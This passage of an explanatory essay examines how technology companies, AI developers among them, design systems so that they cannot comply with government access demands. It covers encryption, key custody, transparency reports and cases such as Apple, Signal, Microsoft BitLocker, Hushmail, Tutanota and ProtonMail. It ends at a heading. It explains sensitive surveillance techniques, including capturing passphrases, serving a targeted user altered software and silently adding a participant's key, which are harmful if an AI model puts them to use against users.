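# Designing AI infrastructure so that the developer cannot comply with access demands

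## Access demands, and the difference between refusing and being unable

An access demand is a legally backed or coercive request by a state for data, encryption keys, technical help or control over a system. The state may also want an artificial intelligence company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company can comply, or it can refuse and argue its case in court. Some companies have instead chosen inability by design, which means building their systems in advance so that they cannot do what the state wants.

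Apple supplied the best-known example in September 2014 with iOS 8, a new version of the iPhone's operating system. Until then, police could send a locked iPhone to Apple with a court order and get data back. Magistrate Judge James Orenstein (2016), in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*, noted at least 70 instances in which Apple had said it could and would unlock a phone if a court ordered it to. Apple also gave agents the wording it wanted in the order. With iOS 8, it announced that it "cannot bypass your passcode" and that answering warrants for data on these phones was "not technically feasible". The protected data included photos, messages, email, contacts, call history and notes, according to the statement as The Intercept (2014) printed it. Time's *Apple* (2014) reported that the change did not cover data in iCloud, Apple's online storage service, a limit that mattered a good deal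 later. A year after the release, Apple (2015) told a federal court that 90% of its devices ran iOS 8 or newer.

### Encryption, keys and signatures

Encryption turns readable text into what looks like a random string of characters. Turning it back takes a key, a short piece of data. In *EncryptionCongress mod (Apple + CALEA)*, the law professor Justin Hurwitz (2017) calls encryption "strong" if no available computing power could find the key by repeated guessing.

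The *Podchasov v Russia Brief* (2021), written for a case at the European Court of Human Rights, explains that messaging apps use keys in pairs. The sender encrypts a message with the recipient's public key, which anyone may know. Only the matching private key, stored on the recipient's phone, can decrypt it. In end-to-end encryption, only the communicating users' devices hold the private keys, so the company that carries the messages cannot read them. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, described what this means for a subpoena in an interview quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple is right to stand firm on encryption*: "It's encrypted and we don't have the key."

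Files on a phone need a different arrangement because the owner unlocks them with a passcode of a few digits, which is easy to guess. Apple therefore combines the passcode with a second number, which the factory puts into each device during manufacture, and uses the combination to protect the keys that encrypt the files. Apple told the court that it does not know this number and that other parts of the phone's system cannot access it. In iOS 8, Apple changed a default setting so that a key derived from the passcode protected the vast majority of files. Apple could still extract some of these files from phones running iOS 7.

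The holder of a private key can also use it to compute a digital signature for a file. Anyone with the public key can then check that the file came from that holder and has not been altered since. An iPhone accepts new system software only if it carries Apple's signature. So after iOS 8, Apple had no key to the data on a locked phone, but it still had the key needed to sign the phone's system software. *Apple Tells the Government to "Think Different" on Encryption* (Weber, 2016) describes how the US government later relied on this signature requirement.

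### "Can't" and "won't"

Apple gave both answers, refusal and inability, in one short brief in October 2015. Drug enforcement agents had seized an iPhone from Jun Feng, a suspect in a methamphetamine case, and could not get past its passcode. Prosecutors in Brooklyn asked for an order requiring Apple to help under the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets federal courts issue orders they need to do their work. Before ruling, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein asked Apple whether the help was feasible and how burdensome it would be.

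Apple replied that the order would be "impossible to perform" on phones running iOS 8 or later, even if it had the phone. Feng's phone ran iOS 7, so Apple could probably extract certain files from its own apps, but not email, calendar entries or data from other companies' apps. Apple conceded that doing this once would be little burden, but still asked the judge to deny the order if he found that the law did not support it. It said the work would take engineers away from their jobs, might require them to testify, and could damage customers' trust and the Apple brand.

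Different judges can weigh reasons like these differently. Apple's history also counted against it. Jurecic (2015), in *DOJ and Apple File Briefs in EDNY Encryption Case*, quotes the government's reply that Apple had "an established track record" of extracting data under such orders. Orenstein sided with Apple in February 2016. By then Apple had told him of nine further requests, covering twelve devices, and it had objected in every case where a court had issued an order.

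Refusing can work, and it is an ordinary thing for a company with a legal argument to do. *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes how Google fought a US government subpoena for its users' search queries in 2006 and surrendered only some of the records. Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL had complied with similar subpoenas without objecting. A user's protection depended on which search engine they had chosen and on the mood of its management, in a year when critics were attacking Google over its censored service in China.

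### Why companies prefer to be unable

A state can punish a refusal. In 2008 Yahoo refused to obey a secret surveillance order that it considered unconstitutional. In its *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt*, the Department of Justice requested a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. Four weeks of defiance would have cost Yahoo more than $26 million. Yahoo lost its challenges and began supplying user data to PRISM, a National Security Agency programme, as Feeney (2014) reported in *Yahoo Faced Huge Fines for Ignoring Government Data Demands*.

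Yahoo's customers knew nothing of this at the time. According to the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*, the government, with the court's permission, showed documents from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to hand over customer information. The public learned of the programme only in 2013. Such secrecy is a large part of the case for designing systems so that the developer cannot comply, because customers can't judge how firmly a company is resisting an order it is forbidden to disclose.

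Companies that are able to give the state access sometimes do so voluntarily, without an order. The telephone company AT&T began helping the National Security Agency within days of the start of a surveillance programme in October 2001. An AT&T engineer later revealed a room at the company that seemed to exist only for copying internet traffic. According to *Cooperation or Resistance?*, the programme lacked a clear legal basis for about seven years, after which Congress authorised it and gave the participants retroactive immunity. Western Union passed copies of international cables to US intelligence during the Second World War and for thirty years afterwards. It stopped when a Senate inquiry exposed the arrangement, then resumed informal cooperation after the attacks of September 2001.

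If a company is able to provide access, every government with power over it can also demand that access. When a US court ordered Apple to help with another iPhone in 2016, the Congressional Research Service's *Court-Ordered Access to Smart Phones* (2016) raised the question of whether Apple would then have to do the same for other countries. Laws that support such demands already exist. CEPA, a policy institute, notes in a survey of national rules that China's criminal law requires decryption for any criminal investigation, and that Canadian courts can order third parties to help with access to encrypted data, even though no Canadian statute directly compels decryption. Signal, which runs an end-to-end encrypted messenger, concludes in a conference keynote that companies that hold private data "will ultimately comply with government mandates", whatever sort of government issues them.

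Companies also have a commercial motive to say they cannot comply. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, American technology companies lost foreign customers, and a reputation for protecting privacy became a selling point. A company that claims inability profits when people believe it, which is a reason to check the claim but does not make it false.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein raises a serious objection to this approach in *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018). He credits companies with bringing surveillance under more scrutiny from courts and Congress when they litigate and lobby. But he argues that they weaken democratic supervision when they change their technology so that the government cannot use powers it lawfully has, a practice he calls "technological unilateralism". Hurwitz similarly points out that strong encryption can defeat a demand even where the government has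 a lawful basis and a legitimate need. A company that destroys its key makes a decision that litigation would have left to a judge, and makes it for every future case, including cases in which nearly everybody would want the police to succeed.

*Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes one such case involving a chatbot. In an American child abuse investigation, a suspect shared some ChatGPT prompts with an undercover officer in an anonymous chat, and the government asked OpenAI who had typed them. Abdalla considers the request properly limited and notes that it helped to solve the case, but warns that the same technique could serve worse ends. If OpenAI had kept no record linking prompts to accounts, it would have had nothing to provide.

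### What an AI developer holds

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights. To train the model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its output. When someone asks the trained model a question, a computer combines their words with the weights to produce an answer. This process is called inference. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and the code to run them has the model.

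A server running a model ordinarily has both the user's words and the model's weights in readable form while it computes the answer, unlike a messaging server, which can relay text it cannot read.

Besides the weights, a developer holds its training data, its code and its users' conversations. Abdalla cites Matt O'Shaughnessy, a technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, as saying that people may tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine, and that AI companies may also keep what they infer about a user. AI agents, which act on a user's behalf in other programs, can access private messages, browsing history, screenshots and login details. How much of this a government can obtain depends on whether the company keeps it and can link it to a person.

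The last asset is influence over what the model will and won't do. The developer partly decides this through training, and can usually change it in the next version. A state may want that influence for itself, or may want the developer to stop using it.

### Four kinds of demand

It helps to sort demands by the act they require of the company, because a design that defeats one may do nothing against another.

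The most common demand is to hand over what the company already has. These requests to AI developers are growing fast. OpenAI received 13 government requests for the content of user accounts in the second half of 2024. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 content requests, 620 requests for non-content data and 28 emergency requests. These figures cover only user data, so they don't show how often governments have asked for weights or training data.

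A state can also require a company to keep data it would otherwise delete. Anthropic explains in its transparency report that a US agency may ask it to preserve data for 90 days, and that such a request does not itself require disclosure, though a disclosure order can follow. A company that relies on deletion to make itself unable to comply can therefore still be ordered to produce any data it had not deleted before the preservation request arrived.

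The state may also want the company to build something. The Intercept's *Apple Slams Order to Hack a Killer's iPhone, Inflaming Encryption Debate* (2016) reports one such order, which would have required Apple to write a new version of iOS for a phone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. An order to build or maintain a means of access is a capability order, and British law has a standing form of it, the technical capability notice.

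The remaining demand, for continuing use of a system or control over it, sets AI developers most clearly apart from phone makers. In 2026 the US Department of War excluded Claude from its supply chain after Anthropic refused to relax contractual bans on using the model for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. In August a California judge found the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic to be unlawful retaliation, according to press reports quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with one judge dissenting. The majority relied partly on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, arguing that the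 ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Pressure for control can be much gentler. Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to. OpenAI described a request and did not mention an order. A company that can restrict a release can expect governments to ask it to do so.

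| Act required | What it can reach at an AI developer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over what the company holds | Weights, training data, user conversations, code | Police obtain a user's chatbot conversations with a warrant |
| Keep what it would delete | User conversations, training data | A US agency asks Anthropic to preserve an account's data for 90 days |
| Build something new | Code, and through it conversations or weights | A court orders Apple to write software that weakens a phone's lock |
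| Give continuing use or control | Use of the weights, influence over the model's behaviour | The Pentagon presses Anthropic to drop two limits on the use of Claude |

### Four tests of a claimed inability

"We cannot comply" can mean several things, and a reader of such a claim should put four questions to the company.

1. Can it do this today, with the keys, software and staff it has?
2. Could it do this after some engineering?
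3. Could it do this through a subsidiary, a parent company or a supplier?
4. Could it do this with its hands on the machine?

Apple's claim for iOS 8 holds up well on the question about today if read as a claim about the phone only. The same photos and messages might also be in an iCloud backup that Apple could read. Weber notes that in the San Bernardino case, Apple gave the FBI the backups it had. The question needs an answer for every copy of the data.

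The iOS 8 claim was weakest on engineering grounds, because of the signing key. Cook's public letter about the San Bernardino order, which Democracy Now! quoted on air, called the software that the government wanted "something we simply do not have, and something we consider too dangerous to create". The first half of that phrase describes what Apple had at the time, but the second half is a refusal, because a company has no reason to call something too dangerous to create unless it could create it. Much of the design work in this field tries to ensure that a developer not only lacks the means of access but also cannot create it.

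The question about subsidiaries and suppliers matters because a company's structure can make it look less able to comply than it is. Under OpenAI's (2024) law enforcement policy, an Irish company served users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, a US company operated under American law, and police sent requests to either company through the same online portal. The shared portal does not show that staff in the United States can read European accounts, but it is a reason to ask, because a corporate group's home state may be able to compel the parent to produce whatever it controls abroad (home-state reach). Suppliers raise the same doubt. A developer that rents its servers should find out what the owner of the building could extract from them, and a phone maker should find out whether the chip factory kept a list of the numbers it put into the devices.

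Physical access is the hardest of the four for an AI developer. Apple could say that having the phone would not help it, because only the owner knew the passcode. An AI model runs on machines that belong to the developer or its cloud provider, in a data centre where their employees can open the racks. A rule against employees logging in to a server, or even software that prevents it, does not address what a technician could do with the machine in hand, or what a government could do after seizing it.

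## Leaving the keys with users and customers

If a provider never receives its users' keys, a government that seizes its servers gets only scrambled data (ciphertext). Messaging apps such as Signal work this way. Some companies offer similar protection for backups and business files, though with more exceptions.

### How an encrypted message travels

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a Signal message for the first time.

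1. When Bob installs the app, his phone makes several key pairs. It keeps the private keys and uploads the public ones to Signal's server.
2. Alice's phone downloads Bob's public keys from the server and makes a new key pair for this conversation.
3. Alice's phone combines its private keys with Bob's public keys. Bob's phone later combines his private keys with Alice's public keys. Both phones arrive at the same secret number, which neither of them has sent.
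4. Both phones compute a series of message keys from this secret. They use a new key for each message and delete the old one.
5. The server holds the ciphertext until Bob's phone collects it.

The shared secret comes from a calculation on an elliptic curve, a set of points with its own rule for addition. One starting point, G, is public. Alice's phone picks a secret number a and publishes A = aG, which means G added to itself a times. Bob's phone likewise picks b and publishes B = bG. Alice's phone then computes aB and Bob's computes bA, which both equal abG, the shared secret. The server has A and B, but it would need a or b to get the secret, and no published method lets an ordinary computer work back from A to a in any practical amount of time.

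Signal repeats this calculation with several key pairs. Since 2023 it has also mixed in a secret protected by different mathematics, designed to resist quantum computers, so an eavesdropper has to break both. This key exchange is called PQXDH (anoni.net community, 2026, *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats*). Because the phones keep replacing their keys, someone who steals the current ones cannot use them to decrypt messages recorded earlier.

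The server still needs the recipient's account to deliver a message, and it can detect when a phone connects and from which network address. Signal has a feature that hides the sender's identity from the server. The company chooses whether to log the rest.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind proved that Signal's compiled code keeps one-to-one messages secret even from an attacker who controls the network and the servers. AI agents wrote the proofs, about 6.5 million lines, in a language that lets a computer check every step. This is unusually strong support for a claim that a developer cannot comply with access demands, but the proofs don't cover group chats or the code that generates keys. They also assume that two users, Alice and Bob, already have each other's genuine public keys. In practice Alice gets Bob's key from Signal's server, which could send her a false one and read whatever she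 encrypts with it. She can detect this if she compares the "safety number" in her app with the one in Bob's. Altered client software could also bypass the encryption.

### What Signal can still produce

Signal's replies to subpoenas show what data a government can still collect when users hold the keys. Fortune (2016) reported on the first subpoena, which concerned two phone numbers. Signal's developer supplied the registration date and last date of use for one number and had no information on the other. When prosecutors in California later asked for names, addresses and correspondence, Signal gave them the same two items for each account. A request from Luxembourg identified a user by profile name, but Signal could not identify the account because its server has profile names only in encrypted form.

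Prosecutors have adapted their requests. A grand jury subpoena issued in Washington, DC, in 2025 listed 37 phone numbers and, according to Signal, specifically requested the times of account creation and last connection. Seven of the numbers had no account, 24 had no relevant data for the period, and Signal provided data on the other six. In October 2026, federal prosecutors there asked about four numbers, using standard instructions that also requested images of cheques and deposit slips. Only one number had an account. Signal gave the date and time the account was created, but only the date of its last connection, because it doesn't keep the time.

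These replies are better evidence than a privacy policy, since a company that lied to a grand jury would risk prosecution. The public record may lag behind, however, because a request can come with an order forbidding Signal to disclose it, as one from Santa Clara County did. The replies also cover only what Signal had stored, not what it could start recording if a state ordered it to. Even the two dates can help an investigator, because they confirm that a phone number has a Signal account and show whether someone has used it lately.

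Telegram, another messaging app, keeps more. In October 2026 US prosecutors filed a letter from the company in their case against a Louisiana man accused of taking part in the attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. *Here's What Telegram Giving Data to the U.S. Government Looks Like* (Cox, 2026) reported that Telegram had shared user data after a court order. *What Telegram hands US investigators, per a court letter* (vpnlab.io editorial team, 2026) listed the data as a user ID, a phone number, the account name, and the network address and time of the last login. An internet provider can often match such an address to a customer. End-to-end encryption would not have kept this data from investigators, because none of it was message content, so Telegram could have withheld it only by not having it.

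Investigators can also seek readable copies of messages from the people in a conversation. Antipov (2026), in *Математику не взломать, а вот истцов в суде — запросто*, reported that US authorities got around Signal's encryption this way, through the plaintiffs in a court case.

### How an encrypted backup works

A backup is harder to protect than a message because it has to survive the loss of the phone. A copy of the key must therefore exist somewhere else, and whoever has that copy can receive a demand for it.

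Apple offers two arrangements for iCloud, and in both the user's device makes the keys. Under the standard one, the device uploads most of the keys to hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant machines in Apple's data centres that store keys and use them on request. This lets a user who signs in on a new phone get everything back, but it also lets Apple read the data if the law compels it to, as MacRumors' *Apple's Data Encryption Changes in the UK Explained* (2025) points out.

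The other arrangement, Advanced Data Protection, is optional. When a user turns it on, Apple deletes those keys from its modules and leaves them only on the user's trusted devices. End-to-end encryption expands from 14 data categories to 23, and the additions include device backups, photos and notes. Apple still stores the files but no longer has the keys to open them.

A user who loses every device still needs a way to recover their keys. The device therefore locks the keys inside a recovery record, which Apple stores and the user opens with a device passcode. A computer with unrestricted access to the record could quickly try all one million six-digit passcodes, so Apple uses a cluster of hardware modules to count the attempts. A majority of the modules must agree before they release a record, and the cluster destroys the record after the tenth failed attempt. Ten guesses at a random six-digit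 passcode have a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. The protection depends on nobody being able to change the modules' software to allow more guesses, and Apple says it has destroyed the access cards that would permit such a change.

Under Advanced Data Protection, Apple still keeps the keys to mail, contacts and calendars, which have to work with other companies' systems. It also keeps access to some metadata, including the dates when files were changed and the files' checksums, which are short codes computed from their contents. An investigator who already has a copy of a file could use its checksum to find out whether an account contains that file.

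Copies held by other people are a larger gap. Apple's iMessage uses end-to-end encryption, but by default an iCloud backup includes a key to the stored messages. A user who turns on Advanced Data Protection secures only their own copy of a conversation. Apple may still be able to read the other person's copy, and most casual users have probably never enabled the feature, according to MacRumors.

The user can also reverse the choice. In *My Disappointment with Apple's Advanced Data Protection for iCloud*, Best quotes Apple's explanation that when someone turns the feature off, the device uploads the keys to Apple again. Best worries that Apple, which controls the operating system, could start that upload itself. The worry is reasonable because the code for sending the keys back is already on the device, though he offers no evidence that Apple has done this. Apple stopped offering the feature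 to new users in Britain in February 2025, after the British government ordered it to provide access.

### Microsoft's recovery keys

A company that keeps recovery keys can be required to hand them over, as Microsoft was with keys for BitLocker, which encrypts the whole disk of a Windows computer. In early 2025, FBI investigators in Guam had three laptops that they could not read but believed held evidence of a plot to steal from the island's Covid unemployment fund. They served Microsoft with a search warrant, and Microsoft gave them the recovery keys. Forbes first reported the case in January 2026, and Microsoft confirmed that it provides such keys under a warrant, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026).

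BitLocker is on by default on many PCs, and Windows commonly saves the recovery key to the owner's Microsoft account. Microsoft receives about 20 requests for keys a year. HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims* notes that in many cases Microsoft cannot comply because the user never backed up the key to its servers. The encryption is the same whether or not Microsoft has a copy of the key.

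Microsoft's default has much in its favour. Far more people forget a password than come under investigation, and without a spare key they would lose their files. The Guam warrant covered three specific machines in an inquiry into fraud against a relief programme, and most people would want a court to be able to grant that kind of access. But an owner who has never heard of the recovery key has not really chosen between these risks, and may believe that nobody else can read an encrypted disk.

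### Four arrangements for business customers

Companies that store data with a cloud provider can choose how much control over the encryption keys to give up. In cloud storage, a data key usually encrypts the file, and a master key encrypts the data key. The provider stores the encrypted data key beside the file, so whoever can use the master key can decrypt both.

By default the provider makes and manages the master key. This protects the customer if someone steals a disk from the data centre, but the provider can decrypt the data whenever it has to.

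Many providers also let the customer create the master key and upload it, an option often called "bring your own key". The customer can replace or delete the key and may get a log of its use, but the provider has the key in its own systems and can use it without asking. Even if the key sits in a hardware module that will not export it, the provider can comply with an order by having the module decrypt the data. A customer-held key in the strict sense is one that the customer controls outside the provider's systems, so an uploaded key does not qualify.

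An external key manager does meet that definition. The customer, or another company it trusts, runs the manager outside the provider's cloud. Whenever the provider needs to open a file, it sends the encrypted data key to the manager, which either returns the decrypted key or refuses. Google and Amazon both sell such services. Google can attach a reason to each request, and one of the listed reasons is a legal demand from a third party. The customer can set its manager to refuse requests made for that reason.

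This works well for data that nobody is using, but less well for a busy application. The key manager may approve thousands of requests a day automatically, and the customer relies on the provider to label them truthfully. Once the provider has the data key, its servers have the file in readable form, and refusing later requests cannot undo that. The customer also risks losing access to its data if the key manager fails.

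The strongest choice is for users or customers to encrypt their data before uploading it. The provider then never has the key or the readable data, but it also cannot search the files, scan them for viruses or run an AI model on them. A company could store old chatbot conversations this way, but an ordinary model server needs readable text to answer a new question.

| Arrangement | Who can use the master key | Does the provider see readable data while processing it? | What an order to the provider can obtain |
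|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed key | Provider | Yes | All the stored data |
| Key supplied by the customer, held by the provider | Provider and customer | Yes | All the stored data, until the customer deletes the key |
| External key manager | Customer, on each request | Yes, after the customer's manager approves | Data in use, and ciphertext |
| Encryption before upload | Customer only | No, and it cannot process the contents | Ciphertext and metadata |

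With either of the last two, a government can still serve its demand on the customer. For many businesses that is the main benefit, because they learn of the demand and can contest it themselves, which they can't do when a provider answers a secret order.

### Ciphertext collected now and broken later

All of these designs leave ciphertext with the provider or on the network, so they protect the data only until someone can break the encryption. Anyone who copies the ciphertext today could decrypt it later if a better method of attack emerges.

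This concern became more pressing in December 2026. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately told operators of national security systems to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It warned that adversaries were "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*.

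Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. They are also unrelated to the papers on post-quantum mathematics that Anthropic published on 30 November. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new NIST standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

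Neither the companies nor the government has said which algorithms are affected, or whether the discoveries weaken or completely break them, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the main guesses from outsiders. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda infers from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", though cryptographers use that word more loosely than most people do. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company received a briefing, advises people to assume that elliptic curves and RSA, an older method, are both affected.

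If Valsorda is right, an attacker might be able to work back from A to a in the calculation that Alice's and Bob's phones performed. Signal uses a different 256-bit curve from P-256, and nobody has said publicly whether it shares the weakness. PQXDH adds the second, post-quantum layer of protection, which conversations held before 2023 lack. DeepMind's proofs would not help, because they assume that the basic cryptographic functions are secure.

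*What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) advises users to keep their software up to date so that they get the new post-quantum algorithms quickly. An update protects what people send from then on, but not copies that someone has already taken. A provider can limit the damage by deleting ciphertext after delivery, as Signal does with messages. A backup service cannot do that, since its customers pay it to keep their data for years, but it can find any stored keys protected by RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography and re-encrypt them with a post-quantum method. Anyone who copied both the files and the old encrypted keys before the change could still attack the older protection.

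## How encrypted services have been ordered to spy on named users

A provider that cannot read its stored data may still be able to change how it handles one customer's future messages or logins. Between 2007 and 2021, authorities in Canada, Germany and Switzerland ordered three email services that advertised their encryption to do this. Each provider still controlled something those messages or logins had to pass through. Hushmail controlled the encryption program, Tutanota controlled the receipt of ordinary email, and ProtonMail controlled the network connection.

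### Hushmail and the captured passphrase

Hushmail, a Canadian email service, promised that "not even a Hushmail employee with access to our servers" could read a customer's encrypted mail. In 2007 the US Drug Enforcement Administration was investigating steroid dealers who used the service. The agency obtained an order from the Supreme Court of British Columbia through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one country gathers evidence for another. According to Geist (2007), the order required Hushmail to decrypt the emails and send them to the American investigators. Hushmail delivered 12 CDs of email from three accounts.

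Each Hushmail customer had a passphrase that protected the private key for decrypting their mail. Originally, the customer's browser downloaded a small program, a Java applet, that decrypted the mail on the customer's computer. Some people found the applet slow and annoying, so in 2006 Hushmail added a version that decrypted mail on its server. In that version, the server briefly had the passphrase at each login but normally did not store it.

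Wired concluded that the authorities had made Hushmail save the passphrase or key when the user logged in, according to The Register's *Hushmail open to Feds with court orders* (2007). This is an inference, because Hushmail's chief technology officer, Brian Smith, would not discuss the case. But he confirmed the method in an exchange with a Wired editor, published as Poulsen and Smith (2007), *Journalist's query*. Someone who controlled the server could read all of an account's stored and later mail, but only after its owner next logged in.

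The order gave access only to the accounts it named. Smith wrote that Hushmail accepted only orders limited to specific accounts and would not agree to broad collection. Hushmail had never challenged an order in court.

### Why a web page is weaker than an installed program

Kevin Poulsen, the editor, then asked about customers who still used the applet. If a court could make Hushmail capture a key on its server, it could presumably make Hushmail send one customer an altered applet that passed the key back. Smith conceded that the browser's "view source" command would not reveal such a change. He wrote that the applet's extra security was "not particularly relevant" when someone targeted an individual account. He did not answer when Poulsen asked whether Hushmail had ever had to do this.

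Hushmail then rewrote its security page to warn that a court might compel it "to treat a user named in a court order differently", as Singel (2007) reported in *Hushmail To Warn Users of Law Enforcement Backdoor*.

Any service that encrypts inside a web page has this weakness, because the server sends the encryption program again at each visit and can usually tell which account is requesting it. The server can send one person an altered program on one visit and the normal one on the next, leaving the target no copy to examine. Nobody else receives the altered version. Some services publish the source code of their web pages, which lets experts look for flaws in the published version but doesn't show what the server sent to a particular person.

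An installed program stays on the device between updates, so researchers can check that copies from many users match. A developer who wants to attack one user has to get that user to install something new. Hushmail told customers that with installed encryption software, they did not have to rely on a website's owner to run the site correctly. Installed software is still vulnerable to targeted updates, which deliver an altered version to one chosen user, but public logs of releases can help expose them.

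### Tutanota and mail copied on arrival

Tutanota, a German service now called Tuta, uses end-to-end encryption for mail between its own customers. Mail from other providers usually arrives in readable form, because email has no automatic end-to-end encryption that works across services. Tutanota's server encrypts this mail on arrival and cannot read it afterwards, so an investigator who wants a readable copy has to get it before it is encrypted.

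In October 2018 a court in Itzehoe, Germany, ordered the encrypted email provider Tutanota to copy mail for investigators from an account that blackmailers had used against several businesses. Tutanota refused. Five months later the court fined it $1,000 and insisted that it comply, according to Fortuna (2019), and the company had to write a function to copy a named account's mail. Tuta's *Transparency Report & Warrant Canary* lists four cases in the first half of 2019 in which the company released mail in real time, and nine in the second half.

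Tutanota then tried to make itself unable to comply with monitoring orders. In June 2019 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled, in a case about Gmail, that a web-based email service was not an "electronic communications service" under the EU rules then in force. Tutanota objected to monitoring requests on that ground, and a regional court in Hanover agreed in 2020. In April 2020 a federal judge ordered the company to monitor two addresses for three months, in an investigation into the financing of terrorist groups. Tutanota replied that it could no longer comply because it had stopped collecting traffic data and had removed the monitoring function from its system. It received 23 requests for real-time content in 2020 and released none.

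This lasted about a year. A regional court in Cologne then ordered Tutanota to monitor an account in another blackmail case, and the company had to build the function by the end of 2020, as CyberScoop reported in *German court forces encrypted email provider Tutanota to provide messages*. In April 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in *StB 47/20* that the terrorism-financing order had been lawful. Section 100a of the German Code of Criminal Procedure requires anyone who provides telecommunications services, or helps to provide them, to make court-ordered monitoring possible. The judges decided that this included email providers, however telecommunications law classified them. They also held that a company can be required to help once an order arrives, even if no law required it to keep monitoring equipment ready beforehand.

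The ruling did not settle what happens to a provider that cannot help. Tutanota had argued mainly about the legal definition, and the three months had already run out. But deleting the function was a weak barrier to compliance, because the company had written it once and could write it again. Tutanota released real-time content in 12 cases in the first half of 2021.

Investigators could still get stored mail and new end-to-end encrypted messages only as ciphertext. CyberScoop called the Cologne function a "backdoor" in its headline but later withdrew the word. The correction was fair because the order, much like a traditional wiretap, applied to one mailbox and to mail that Tutanota's server had always received in readable form. Tutanota's co-founder Matthias Pfau warned in *Enough Is Enough* (Pfau, 2021) that such orders could become a precedent for forcing companies to compromise end-to-end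 encryption itself.

German courts still use this method. Posteo, another privacy-minded email provider, handed over email content twice in 2025, both times under court-ordered monitoring, according to Heise's *Posteo and Mailbox.org*. It handed over no names or payment details that year, because it does not store them with its accounts.

### ProtonMail and the activist's network address

In 2021 French police wanted information about a ProtonMail address used by activists who had occupied buildings in Paris. ProtonMail is Swiss, and Swiss law forbids it to give data directly to a foreign government. The police therefore sent their request to the Swiss authorities through Europol, the EU's police agency (Euronews, 2021). The Swiss authorities then issued a binding order to ProtonMail.

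ProtonMail did not normally record its users' IP addresses, but Swiss law let the authorities make it start doing so for a specific account in a criminal investigation. In one such case, it recorded a user's IP address and handed it over. Proton, which runs the service, says it had no legal way to appeal. Swiss law entitled the user to learn of the request, but the company delayed the notice by up to eight months and kept logging, according to The Next Web (2021).

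Proton did not hand over any messages. It argues that the police already knew who and where the activist was, so they were probably after the emails, which the encryption protected. That is plausible, but Proton is guessing at the police's motives. Its broader claim that legal orders can never compromise its users' emails goes too far, because Proton receives ordinary mail in readable form before encrypting it and also serves a web version of its software. The 2021 order did not test either of these.

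Proton had warned in 2014 that it might have to log an IP address, in a document about which threats its service covered. It added a clearer warning to its privacy policy on 6 September 2021, after the activists had made the case public (Trujillo, 2021, *Protonmail clarifies its privacy policies*).

A user can avoid the problem by connecting through Tor, a network that passes traffic through several relays so that the service never receives the user's real address. Proton has offered a site for Tor users since 2017. In October 2021 it won a Swiss ruling that email services are not telecommunications providers, which freed it from some duties to keep and hand over data. Tor protects users better than the ruling does, because a legislature can reverse the ruling, but an order cannot make Proton log an address it never receives.

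### The proposal for a silent extra participant

These cases all involved email, which exposes more information than a modern messaging app. In November 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested something similar for end-to-end encrypted chats. They wrote in an essay for the website Lawfare that a provider could silently add the police to a conversation.

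The idea relies on the provider telling each user's phone which keys to encrypt for. In a group chat, Alice's phone gets the list of members and their public keys from the server. The server could add a key belonging to the police. Alice's phone would then encrypt her message for that key too, and the police would receive a copy they could read. The encryption algorithm would not change. The app would normally announce a new member or device, so the provider would also have to suppress that notice.

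Levy and Robinson compared this method to the crocodile clips that police once attached to telephone lines. The comparison has some force because the method needs no master key that could open everybody's messages, works on one named target at a time, and reveals nothing sent before the police joined.

In May 2019, 47 organisations, companies and experts, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, replied in an open letter. They mainly objected that the proposal destroys authentication, the assurance that a key belongs to the right person. They also pointed out that hiding the extra participant would mean changing the app so that it misled its users. The crocodile clip comparison is inaccurate here because a clip goes on one line, whereas the code for hiding a participant would probably be on every customer's phone. A dishonest employee or a hacker who broke into the provider could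 also use it. Levy responded that he and Robinson had meant the idea as a starting point for discussion.

### Key transparency

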